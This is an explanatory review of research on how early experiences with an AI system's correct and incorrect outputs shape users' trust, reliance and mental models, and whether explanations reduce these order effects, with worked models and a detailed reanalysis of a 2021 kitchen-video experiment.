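# First impressions of AI systems: how early experience shapes trust, and whether explanations undo it

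## First impressions, trust and reliance: the terms and the question

A first impression of an AI system is the judgement a user forms from its first few outputs. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study whether that judgement still affects how much users trust the system, and how far they follow it, after they have seen plenty of other evidence. This matters in practice because nearly every system makes mistakes, and when a given user encounters them is largely a matter of chance.

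*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) reports an experiment on whether the order in which people see a system's correct answers and mistakes affects how accurate they think it is. Participants checked the names a classifier had given to the animals in 40 photographs of insects and spiders. A classifier is a program that sorts images into categories, but this one was simulated, and an entomologist on the team had written its answers. Some participants saw the 19 correct names first, and others saw the 21 mistakes first. Both groups saw the same photographs and names overall, so the classifier's accuracy was 47.5% for each. Of the 111 people analysed, 55 had at least a year of university coursework in entomology. Among these trained participants, those who saw the correct names first gave a higher final estimate of the system's accuracy than those who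 saw the mistakes first. Among the novices, order made no detectable difference, and they overestimated the classifier either way.

The same evidence produced different opinions in one group but not in the other. Researchers disagree about whether such effects are common, in which direction they go, and whether explaining the system's outputs removes them. Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things under the same name.

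### Trust and reliance

The usual definition of trust comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A driver trusts a car's lane-keeping if they feel sure it will cope with a wet motorway. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the car steer.

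Trust and reliance often go together, but Lee and See say that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only where circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand, because there is no time to engage it or engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system without trusting it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists reasons for doing so that have little to do with trust, including saving time, reducing workload and finding out what the system can do. A questionnaire rating of trust is therefore weak evidence about what the same person will do with the system's next output.

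Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, as when a participant accepts "brown argus" as the name of a metalmark butterfly. Under-reliance means ignoring the system when it is right, as when a participant rejects a correct "desert tarantula". Engineers already called much the same failures misuse and disuse, and Lee and See illustrate them with real cases. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not intervene as it crashed an Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators refused to use automated controllers and lost whatever benefit the machines offered.

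Counting how often people agree with an AI cannot separate good judgement from compliance. A user who accepts every output will be right 95% of the time with a system that is 95% accurate, but only 47.5% of the time with the insect classifier. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They argue that studies should instead measure whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, which they call appropriate reliance. This requires the experimenter to record whether the AI was right each time.

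Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is only one cause of over-reliance. Nourani and colleagues describe their novices as prone to it, but someone who cannot tell one small butterfly from another may study every label carefully and still accept the wrong ones. The paper also offers this inability to spot errors as a possible explanation, which seems more natural than automation bias.

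A user also has a mental model of the system, which consists of beliefs about what it does well, what it does badly and how it works. Someone who thinks the classifier is good with spiders and poor with butterflies can use that belief to decide which labels to check. A belief about overall accuracy is the crudest kind of mental model. Two users may agree that a system is right about half the time but disagree about which cases it gets right.

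### Two effects with one name

"Anchoring" causes particular confusion here, because researchers use it for two different effects.

In the older sense of anchoring, a person's estimate stays too close to a number or answer they have just seen. For *Overcoming Anchoring Bias* (2023), Haag, Stingl and colleagues ran two experiments in which a total of 390 participants estimated fair market prices for used cars from a German online portal. On some trials, participants first saw a high asking price or an unrelated advertisement. The anchor here is the seller's price, but in other studies it is the AI's own answer. Rastogi and colleagues, in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), argue that people who see a model's decision fix on it and stop exploring alternatives. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins describes one of their experiments, in which online workers predicted whether a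 student would pass or fail a class with the help of a model's recommendation. The question in his title is fair because a decent model's recommendation is evidence, unlike a classic anchor, which can be an arbitrary number, so people may be right to move towards the recommendation.

Shopping sites now show AI summaries above customer reviews. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four Amazon products after reading each product's description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and once more after reading the other. Summaries shifted opinions more when people read them before the reviews than after, while reviews had about the same influence in either position. This comparison by source is exploratory. The preregistered analysis pools summaries and reviews, and shows only that ratings moved about a quarter of a point further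 towards the sources, on a five-point scale, among people who read the summary first. The paper's broader claim that the first source anchors judgement fits the summaries but not the reviews. Participants were also poor judges of what influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in roughly 27 to 28%.

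Despite the paper's title, the experiment changed shoppers' opinions of a camera or a leash. It leaves open whether a shopper who has seen one bad summary will distrust the next. That would be anchoring in the other sense researchers use, in which a person sticks to an early judgement of how good the AI is as further evidence comes in. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) use the word this way in their study of kitchen videos, *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, and treat anchoring as closely related to a first impression. Research on first impressions of AI systems concerns this second kind of anchoring.

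The two effects can work against each other. Someone who has stopped trusting a system after three bad answers is unlikely to move their own judgment towards its fourth.

### Why researchers manipulate order

If a survey found that people with good early experiences of an AI system trust it more a month later, that would be weak evidence that first impressions shape trust. Those people may have had a better system or easier tasks, and their greater trust may be correct.

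Changing only the order removes that problem. If two groups see the same outputs in different orders, and participants are assigned to an order at random, only the order can cause a systematic difference between the groups at the end. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) applies this logic to an image task and adds a third group, for whom the system's accuracy stays level throughout. Without this baseline, a gap between the other two groups could mean that early successes raised opinions, that early failures lowered them, or both.

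Psychologists call any such difference an order effect. It is a primacy effect when early evidence counts for more than it should and a recency effect when late evidence does. A lasting first impression is a primacy effect. An experiment can also find a recency effect, where people who saw the system's errors first might end up thinking better of it than people who saw them last, because the successes are fresh in their minds.

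In these designs, the two groups have seen the same evidence only when they reach the end. Suppose an unbiased participant in the insect study reports, every five photographs, the share of names that have been correct so far. After 20 photographs the share is 95% in the correct-first order and zero in the errors-first order. Both reach 47.5% after 40, but the eight reports average about 80% in the correct-first order and 17% in the errors-first order. Nourani and colleagues asked for a trust rating every five photographs and compared the averages of the eight ratings, which would differ even if nobody had formed a lasting impression. The accuracy estimates they collected after the last photograph are a much fairer test. The correct-first group had just seen 21 mistakes in a row, which should have lowered its estimates, but among trained participants its estimates were still higher.

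Grouping every success at one end is artificial, because ordinary users meet errors mixed in with correct answers. But according to the kitchen-video paper, designers have little or no control over when users of an exploratory tool run into its mistakes, so some users will run into them early.

### What explanations were supposed to do

If people rely on an early opinion because they have no better information, then giving them better information should help. Researchers tested explanations in the hope that they would provide that information.

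Explanations can be local or global. A local explanation accounts for one output. In the insect study, it was a coloured patch over the parts of the photograph that supposedly led to the label. For a refused loan, it might state what the applicant would have to change to get approval. A global explanation describes the system as a whole, such as by giving its overall accuracy, the data its makers trained it on, or the features that usually matter most to its decisions. Ma (2024) sorts the common techniques this way in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of experiments with users, and argues that they are needed because people who cannot see how a model works form wrong mental models of it, and then trust or use it in the wrong situations.

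Local explanations seem better suited to the problem of first impressions. A user who sees that the highlighted patch covers a leaf instead of the insect has a reason to reject the label, whatever they thought of the system before. If the patch covers the wing markings, a user with a low opinion of the system has a reason to reconsider. In principle, users can then judge each output separately, regardless of the order in which they saw them.

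Even before looking at direct tests, there are reasons to doubt that explanations undo first impressions. An explanation helps only a person who reads it and knows enough to judge it. In Haag and colleagues' used-car experiments, showing people which features of a car affected its price did not by itself weaken the effect of the anchors, although an AI verdict on whether the displayed price was fair did help. Those experiments tested anchoring on a number, so they don't establish whether explanations change impressions of a system. The insect study is more relevant, since order still affected its trained participants even though everyone saw highlighted patches. But it had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the effect would have been larger without them.

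### Three outcomes, and how to read the results

Experiments on first impressions measure up to three things:

- Rated trust, for example on a scale from 1 (distrust) to 7 (trust), or as the average of several questionnaire items.
- Behaviour. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the switch rate, which is how often people who disagree with the AI at first move to its answer. Pesenti and colleagues let participants move a box that the system has drawn around a face, and measure how far the two boxes overlap.
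- Estimated accuracy, usually a percentage that participants give at the end.

These outcomes can give different results within a single study. In the insect experiment, order clearly affected estimated accuracy, but its effect on the trust questionnaire that participants filled in after the last photograph fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Many of the experiments use a two-by-two design, which combines two factors with two levels each to make four groups. In the insect study, the factors were order and training. A main effect is the average difference one factor makes across both levels of the other. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. In the insect study, for example, order changed the accuracy estimates of trained people but not those of novices. The main effect of order is misleading there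 because it averages a real difference among trained people with almost none among novices.

Papers report results in a form like F(1, 107) = 13.13, which is the figure for that interaction. F compares the variation that a factor or interaction produces with the ordinary variation among people in the same group. The 1 reflects a comparison with two levels, and 107 is the 111 participants minus the four groups. The accompanying p-value is the probability of an F at least this large if the factor made no difference. It doesn't measure the size of the effect, so researchers often also give partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. In a design like this one, it equals F divided by the sum of F and the second number in the brackets, so for the interaction it is 13.13 / 120.13, or about 0.11. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium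 and 0.14 large. The effect of order on users' errors in the kitchen-video experiment, F(1, 106) = 6.55, has a partial eta squared of 0.058. Even with a "medium" effect like this, other things account for about 94% of the variation, and many individuals will go against the trend.

If explanations undo first impressions, order should matter less to people who see explanations than to people who do not. This is a prediction about an interaction between order and explanations. An experiment can find that explanations make everyone more accurate or more confident without supporting it. A study with fewer than 30 people in each group can easily miss a modest interaction, so the absence of a significant one does not prove that explanations have no effect on first impressions.

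## Theories of why early experience might count for more

An order effect is a bias only if the order contained no useful information for the user. To judge that, researchers need some idea of what an unbiased user would conclude from the same outputs. They usually work this out using Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

### The unbiased user

Suppose a system has a fixed accuracy, unknown to the user, and each output is right or wrong independently of the others, like the tosses of a bent coin. Before seeing any outputs, the user considers every accuracy between 0 and 100% equally likely. Statisticians call this starting belief a uniform prior. Bayes' rule then gives a simple estimate of the accuracy:

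estimate = (correct outputs + 1) / (all outputs + 2)

A user who sees two correct outputs estimates the system's accuracy at 2/3 and then 3/4. Two errors then lower the estimate to 3/5 and 1/2. A user who sees the two errors first drops to 1/3 and 1/4, then rises to 2/5 and 1/2 after two correct outputs. The formula uses only the totals, so the order doesn't change the final estimate.

An optimist ends with a higher estimate than a pessimist, but each reaches the same estimate under both orders. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) notes that this holds for anyone with a single prior, and then considers people who find several priors reasonable. If such a person keeps only some of those priors after the first few outputs, that choice affects everything they conclude later. This produces a primacy effect even though they apply Bayes' rule correctly to every prior they have kept.

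Sometimes order should matter. If the user in the example thinks the developer replaced the model after the second output, they should judge the new model by the last two outputs alone. They would then end at 1/4 after seeing the correct outputs first and at 3/4 after seeing the errors first, which is a very large recency effect but involves no mistake. In the second of two experiments by Pesenti and colleagues, participants worked through two sessions believing that the model had changed in between, which gave them a good reason to put more weight on the second session. People who use a commercial chatbot are often in the same position, because the company can change the model at any time.

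Early evidence deserves extra weight when somebody chose it to make a good impression. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, asked 723 people to judge whether five hidden sticks were longer or shorter than five inches on average. A contestant with a known interest in one answer could see all five sticks and revealed one. About two-thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a stick that only slightly favoured the contestant's side, they leaned towards the opposite answer, averaging 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The remaining participants averaged 50.1. By the same reasoning, a buyer who sees a mediocre demonstration from a vendor can infer that the vendor had nothing better to show. A weak start doesn't justify that inference if an experimenter assigned the order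 at random.

### The belief-adjustment model

Psychologists' best-known account of order effects is the belief-adjustment model, which Hogarth and Einhorn published in its full form in 1992. In this model, people hold a current belief and adjust it with each new piece of evidence:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ [s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the belief after the kth piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term s(xₖ) is the person's own assessment of that piece, R is the reference point they compare it with, and wₖ is the weight they give it.

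The model has an adding version and an averaging version. People evaluating a claim treat each piece of evidence as for or against it, so R is zero and they add to or subtract from their current belief, Sₖ₋₁. Barnett and colleagues, who test the model against their own, give the weight in this version as α × Sₖ₋₁ for negative evidence and β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁) for positive evidence, where α and β are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. People estimating a quantity, such as a system's accuracy, compare each piece of evidence with their current belief, so R is Sₖ₋₁ and the new belief is an average of the old belief and the new evidence.

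*Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes a contrast or surprise effect in the adding version. The stronger a belief is, the more bad news reduces it and the less good news raises it. An error therefore reduces trust in a system more when that trust was high to begin with.

Suppose a user's belief starts at 0.5. Each correct output moves it 30% of the way to 1, and each error moves it 30% of the way to 0. Both versions of the model produce these updates when every output is either right or wrong. The table compares this user with the unbiased user and with a third user, whose adjustment rate drops from 30% to 10% for the last two outputs.

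| User | Order | Start | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | correct first | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Unbiased | errors first | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Constant 30% | correct first | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Constant 30% | errors first | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 30%, then 10% | correct first | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
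| 30%, then 10% | errors first | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

At a constant adjustment rate of 30%, the user who saw the errors first ends up with the higher opinion, which is a recency effect. The last output makes up 30% of the final belief and the first only about 10%, because each later adjustment overwrites part of it. If the rate instead falls from 30% to 10% over the sequence, the last output makes up 10% and the first 17%, which is a primacy effect.

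The unbiased user's rate also falls, from 1/3 to 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which is just fast enough for each of the four outputs to count equally. So a user can become harder to move without being biased. After 50 outputs, an unbiased user should close only about 2% of the gap in response to the next one. Primacy arises when people's rates fall faster than the evidence justifies, and recency when they fall too slowly.

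Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts when primacy or recency will occur. If people report their belief after every piece of mixed evidence, they adjust it step by step, and the model predicts recency. If they report only once, at the end of a short and simple series, they tend to form an opinion from the first items and adjust it once for the rest, which produces primacy. Complicated material makes people more likely to adjust step by step, and so to show recency, even if they report only at the end. In a long series, which Hogarth and Einhorn define as 17 items or more, people pay less attention as the series goes on, and primacy becomes more likely.

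The adding version predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way, because each correct output removes some fraction of the remaining doubt, and multiplying fractions gives the same answer in any order. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested predictions of this kind and found recency when the evidence was mixed. The effect was larger when the pieces of evidence were further apart, and it remained even after participants were trained in the task.

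Results elsewhere are mixed. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* describes one experiment in which people gave more weight to later cases when judging how well a symptom predicted a disease, and another in which they gave more weight to earlier cases when judging how closely two things vary together. Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2020) say that studies of simple perceptual decisions also disagree about whether early or late evidence counts for more, and they propose a single framework to explain both patterns.

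The model implies that, in research on AI systems, the experimenter's schedule of questions can influence whether primacy or recency appears. In the insect study, the repeated trust ratings should encourage recency, but the length of the series should encourage primacy, so the model doesn't clearly predict which effect to expect.

### Anchors and changed meanings

A falling rate of adjustment describes primacy but doesn't fully explain it. One explanation is that people start from an initial value and stop adjusting too soon. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) circulated this idea among decision researchers in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, and their 1974 article of the same title made it famous. In the best-known demonstration, one group of students had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and another group estimated the same product written from 8 down to 1. The median estimate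 was 512 in the first group and 2,250 in the second, both far below the correct answer of 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards too little.

The demonstration shows an order effect, since both groups saw the same eight numbers in different orders. Similarly, a user who first gets several good answers might estimate that the system is "about 90% accurate" and then lower that estimate too little as errors appear.

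Psychologists now doubt that insufficient adjustment explains anchoring in general. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) calls this explanation too narrow and favours the selective accessibility model, in which people first look for reasons why the anchor might be right and then judge with those reasons in mind. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move steadily in one direction away from an anchor, as the original theory requires. But *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) found insufficient adjustment when people had come up with the starting value themselves. A first impression of a system is more like a starting value of that kind than a price on a web page, so the older theory may still be useful here.

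The two explanations suggest different remedies. If users adjust too little, asking them to reconsider their estimate might be enough. If they mainly remember the outputs that fit their first opinion, reminding them of the ones that don't would help more.

In 1946, Solomon Asch proposed a different explanation, that the early words in a description change the meaning of the later ones. He read people a list of traits belonging to an imaginary person, starting with "intelligent" and "industrious" and ending with "stubborn" and "envious". Others heard the list backwards and formed a worse impression. Stubbornness in an intelligent person can look like standing by a considered view, while in an envious person it looks like spite. Similarly, a user who has seen an AI system do good work may regard a wrong butterfly name as a near miss, while one who has seen a string of failures may regard it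 as typical.

Asch's account applies only to evidence whose meaning can change. Numbers have fixed meanings, yet *Number averaging behavior* reports a primacy effect when people averaged them. It also notes that lists of food words produce the effect, and suggests treating impressions of personality as one case of how people combine any series of items. The simplest alternative to Asch's account is that people pay less attention as a list goes on. If so, primacy should weaken in tasks that force users to examine every output, such as checking the name on each photograph. If Asch is right, primacy should persist in those tasks as long as the errors are open to interpretation.

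### Misreading later evidence

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) presents a mathematical model of confirmatory bias, the tendency to interpret ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes. In the model, a person judges which of two hypotheses is true. For an AI system, these might be that it is reliable and gets 75% of its outputs right, or that it is unreliable and gets only 25% right. The user starts out undecided. Once they lean one way, they misread each contrary output as a supporting one with probability *q*. They always read supporting outputs correctly, and they are unaware of their misreadings.

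The user is unbiased if *q* is 0, and the first output settles their view permanently if *q* is 1. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and the user sees two correct outputs followed by two errors. They have a 25% chance of misreading both errors, a 50% chance of misreading one, and a 25% chance of reading both correctly and ending up undecided. On average, they finish about 82% sure that the system is reliable. If the errors come first, the average is 18%. This is a strong primacy effect, but the model only covers beliefs about which of two descriptions is true, so it cannot represent a user who correctly concludes that the system is right about half the time.

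More experience does not necessarily correct a mistaken first impression. In Rabin and Schrag's model, users can become permanently convinced of the wrong hypothesis if they misread contrary evidence as support often enough. If θ is the probability that an output points to the truth, and *q* is the probability that a user misreads an output that contradicts their current belief, this can happen when *q* is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ). Above that threshold, a user who believes the wrong hypothesis sees more apparent support for it than evidence against it. For θ = 0.75, the threshold is one-third, and with *q* at 0.5, about 13% of users never recover, however many outputs they see.

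As evidence for confirmatory bias, Rabin and Schrag describe an experiment by Darley and Gross in which 70 undergraduates assessed a nine-year-old girl's reading level. Students who had seen her in what looked like a poor neighbourhood put it at 3.90 school grades, compared with 4.29 among those who had seen her in a well-off one. Other students also watched her answer questions with mixed success. Although they all saw the same answers, their estimates were further apart, at 3.71 for the poor neighbourhood and 4.67 for the well-off one. This widening is hard to explain by insufficient adjustment, which would make the gap narrow slowly.

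An experiment by Bruner and Potter shows how an early guess can do harm without any such misreading. Participants watched blurred pictures come into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who started with a very blurred version identified the pictures, compared with more than half of those who started with a slightly blurred one, although everyone reached the same final sharpness. Rabin and Schrag point out that the first group may have ignored the clearer images, which could be rational if paying attention takes effort. Users who have made up their minds about an AI tool may likewise ignore later evidence about it.

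People can misread later evidence to fit a first impression only if that evidence is ambiguous. A teacher can take an unclear answer as creative or foolish, depending on their opinion of the pupil, but has much less freedom with a multiple-choice test. This kind of order effect should therefore be weak when an AI system's errors are obvious. It should also be weak when users cannot detect errors at all, because they will not notice that the first few outputs were bad. It should be strongest when early failures are clear enough for users to form an opinion but later ones leave room for doubt. This fits the insect study reasonably well, although the training could also have worked simply by making errors visible to participants, with no misreading afterwards.

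It is often sensible to interpret an unclear output in light of earlier ones. If a system has been right 19 times in a row, it is probably reasonable to assume that a surprising twentieth answer is right too. But it is a mistake to then count that answer as a twentieth success, because this uses the first 19 twice. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models people who make this mistake. They decide what an ambiguous signal means, then update their beliefs as if the signal had been clear. As a result, two people who see the same signals can end up disagreeing more than they did before.

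However, confirmation bias does not always produce primacy. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) models a person who hears two opinions in turn, and finds that they usually end up closer to the second. Primacy appears only in a special case where attempts at persuasion backfire. Researchers therefore cannot infer a lasting first impression from confirmation bias alone. Which opinion has more influence also depends on how far people move when they do accept contrary evidence.

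### Users who give up

All these theories assume that the user keeps observing the system. Outside the laboratory, someone who gets two bad answers from a new tool may stop using it. Denrell and March described this problem in 2001 as the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, hot or cold. People repeat what went well and avoid what went badly, so if they were unlucky at first, they never collect the evidence that would correct their impression.

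Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and users abandon it if its first two outputs are wrong. The 9% of users who see two wrong outputs leave with an estimate of 25%, by the formula for the unbiased user, and keep that estimate. Everyone else continues and eventually learns the true figure. The average belief across all users is then about 66% instead of 70%, although nobody has misread or forgotten anything.

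Unlike the others, this mechanism makes early distrust last longer than undeserved early trust, provided that users notice the system's faults. After early failures, people use the system less and so see less evidence that it works. Undeserved early successes lead to more use, which exposes the faults. But someone who starts out impressed and stops checking the answers misses those faults, so over-reliance can last just as long as distrust.

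People who give up after a bad start see fewer outputs than people who continue, so the hot-stove effect isn't strictly an order effect. An experiment that makes everyone view the same 40 photographs removes it. Such experiments can isolate what happens in people's judgement, but they may understate how much a bad start affects users who are free to leave.

### Formulas for trust in machines

Engineers have developed their own models of how trust changes, mainly so that a robot can estimate its operator's trust without repeatedly asking. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust with a beta distribution, a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two quantities. Call their starting values *a* and *b*. Each success by the robot adds an amount *u* to the first, and each failure adds an amount *v* to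 the second. Predicted trust is the average of the curve:

trust = (a + u × successes) / (a + b + u × successes + v × failures)

If *a*, *b*, *u* and *v* are all 1, this is the unbiased user's formula. Guo and Yang mainly change it by letting failures count for more than successes, as failures did for most people in their data. They illustrate this with *u* = 20 and *v* = 50. If *a* and *b* are both 50, trust starts at 0.5. Two successes raise it to 0.64, and two failures then lower it to 0.375. If the failures come first, trust drops to 0.25 and then rises to the same 0.375.

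The model therefore cannot produce an order effect in final trust, because its formula uses only the number of successes and failures, however heavily failures count. Early outputs move even an unbiased user more, since the user has little else to go on. This can explain Guo and Yang's observation that a first failure may reduce trust substantially while a later one may not. A large early drop does not by itself show that the user will hold the failure against the system later.

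Guo and Yang tested the formula on trust ratings from 39 people, each of whom worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. Most participants' trust fluctuated at first and then settled, as the formula predicts. But some people's trust swung widely throughout, and four people reported almost no trust at any point. Guo and Yang suggest that personality differences, such as a general willingness to trust machines, may explain these patterns. The comparison does not show whether the same people's final trust would have been different if the drones had failed earlier or later. Guo and Yang also assume that the robot's ability never changes.

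The two earlier models update trust by a linear rule, and such rules can produce order effects. If only a fixed share of trust carries over from one update to the next, older outputs count for less than recent ones, as with the constant 30% rate. Adding and subtracting fixed amounts can also produce order effects once trust reaches either end of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5 and moving in steps of 0.3, two successes followed by two failures leave trust at 0.4, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.6.

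None of these formulas produces primacy. A model can produce it only if later outputs lose weight faster than they do for the unbiased user, or if an output's weight depends on the user's existing opinion. Guo and Yang's formula would show a lasting first impression if, for example, failures counted for less among users who already trusted the robot.

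## The 2021 kitchen-video experiment

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) had people use a tool for searching cooking videos. They varied whether people encountered the tool's strengths or weaknesses first, and whether they saw explanations. People who encountered the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes in their task but underrated what the tool did well. Explanations made no detectable difference to either result, and the researchers concluded that explanations alone cannot overcome first impressions. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from explanations.

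### The tool and the task

A tutorial video introduced a restaurant owner who wanted to know whether her staff were following the kitchen rules. She had 30 surveillance videos, six from each weekday of one week. Each video showed one cook preparing one dish. Participants had to check nine rules, which the researchers called policies, and answer yes or no to each.

Participants used a search tool that sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. They chose an action, an object and a location from three drop-down lists, or left some of these open. A search for an onion being peeled at any location returned 10 matches and 20 non-matches. Participants could also watch any video themselves.

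Unlike the simulated insect classifier, the tool ran on a real model. A neural network labelled each frame with what it detected, such as "wash", "carrot" and "sink". A second, probabilistic model then corrected these labels using patterns in the order of activities. The tool's mistakes were therefore genuine, and the researchers wrote policies that would expose them.

Four policies dealt with things the model detected reliably, such as carrots. Nourani, Rahman and colleagues (2020) reported accuracy above 92% for each of these in *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI with Interactive Video*, a short early report on the experiment. Four others dealt with things the model detected poorly, such as pineapples. For these, the tool often returned videos that didn't match the search, or missed a video that showed someone breaking the rule. The ninth policy, an attention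 check, stated that employees wash their hands immediately after entering the kitchen. This sounds plausible, but the staff did not always do it, so people who answered yes had probably not watched the videos.

One policy barred employees from using pineapples more than three days a week. A participant might search for pineapples and count the days with a match. If the tool had wrongly matched a video from a fourth day, they could catch the error by watching the matched videos. If it had missed a pineapple, they would have to look through the unmatched videos, which outnumbered the matched ones for most searches. Participants' performance on the weakness policies therefore depended on how much they checked for themselves.

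About half the participants saw three kinds of explanation when they opened a video:

- Highlighted segments under the progress bar showed which parts of the video the model had used for its answer.
- For whichever segment the participant clicked, a list gave the three combinations of action, object and location that the model thought most likely.
- A set of bars showed how confident the model was about each component in that segment.

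All three are local explanations. People with explanations also saw a thumbnail of the frame most relevant to their search, while the others saw the middle frame of the video. The comparison therefore tests the explanations and a more informative results page together.

### The design

The other factor was the order of the policies. Some participants had the four strength policies at the top of their list and the four weakness policies at the bottom, and the rest had the reverse. The attention check was always in the middle. Participants did not have to follow the list order. People in pilot tests had worked from top to bottom, and the tutorial video encouraged participants to do the same, but Nourani and colleagues do not report how many did. Letting participants skip around probably made an order effect harder to find, because those who did would have made the two groups more alike.

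The researchers recruited 116 university students, who took part online for class credit, and excluded six who failed the attention check. The remaining 110 were spread across four randomly assigned groups:

| | Strengths first | Weaknesses first |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 28 | 26 |
| Without explanations | 29 | 27 |

Nourani and colleagues had four hypotheses:

- H1: People who meet weaknesses early will use the system less and rely on it less.
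- H2: Positive first impressions improve people's mental models, and negative ones impair them.
- H3: Explanations reduce or eliminate the effect of first impressions on reliance.
- H4: Explanations improve both task performance and mental models.

H3 matters most for whether explanations undo first impressions, and it is the only one of the four that predicts an interaction.

After the last policy, participants estimated how accurately the system detected nine components, four of them strengths and five weaknesses. They gave each estimate as a percentage and marked their confidence in it as low or high. Then, for each of three searches, they saw four video frames and predicted whether the system would count each one as a match, again marking their confidence as low or high. Participants who had seen explanations also rated how much they had used each kind and how helpful it was. The researchers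 had also logged how long people worked and how many searches they made.

Participants did not rate their trust in the system. They estimated its overall accuracy, but Nourani and colleagues do not report these estimates, which would have allowed a direct comparison with the insect study.

### The results

The table shows the results for nine measures. Each F has 1 and 106 degrees of freedom, and the figure in brackets is partial eta squared.

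| Measure | Effect of order | Effect of explanations | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policies answered wrongly | Lower with weaknesses first, F = 6.55 (0.058) | None found | None found |
| Time on the task | None found | None found | None found |
| Estimated accuracy on strengths | Lower with weaknesses first, F = 6.24 (0.056) | None found | Not reported |
| Confidence in those estimates | Lower with weaknesses first, F = 3.94 (0.036) | None found | Not reported |
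| Estimated accuracy on weaknesses | None found | None found | None found |
| Confidence in those estimates | None found | None found | None found |
| Correct predictions of the system's output | None found | None found | None found |
| Confidence in those predictions | Not reported | Higher with explanations, F = 4.12 (0.035) | F = 5.20 (0.047) |
| Searches per policy | None found | Fewer with explanations, F = 4.94 (0.045) | Not reported |

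The experiment did not support H3 or H4. Explanations did not make people better at checking policies, estimating the system's accuracy or predicting its output, and the effect of order on errors did not detectably depend on explanations. H2 held only for beliefs about the system's strengths. The evidence for H1 is indirect because the experiment did not measure reliance directly.

The effect of order on errors is about half a standard deviation, but the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for partial eta squared runs from roughly 0.003 (negligible) to 0.16 (large). Nourani and colleagues plot the error rates but don't state the averages, so it is hard to say how many more policies the strengths-first group got wrong.

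Three tests on each of nine measures make 27 tests. If neither order nor explanations affected anything, an average of one or two tests would still be significant by chance. Six were significant, so they are probably not all due to chance. But none of the six has a p-value below 0.01, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The result for confidence about strengths is the weakest, with a p-value just under 0.05.

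### Did a good start give people a better mental model?

Nourani and colleagues write in their abstract that people who saw strengths first "built a more accurate mental model of the system competencies". Later summaries tend to leave out the word "competencies". Pesenti and colleagues, for example, describe the result as a more accurate mental model of the AI. The experiment measured three kinds of knowledge about the system, and order affected only one. People who saw strengths first gave better estimates of how well the system detected things like carrots, but they were no better at judging how well it detected things like pineapples or at predicting what it would do with a particular frame.

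Even the result for strengths may reflect a higher opinion of the system instead of better knowledge. The true accuracy for these components was above 92%, so there was hardly any room to overestimate it. Someone who had learned nothing about individual components but rated them all at 90% would seem very well informed about strengths such as carrots and badly informed about weaknesses such as pineapples. The estimates for weaknesses are therefore needed to tell optimism from understanding.

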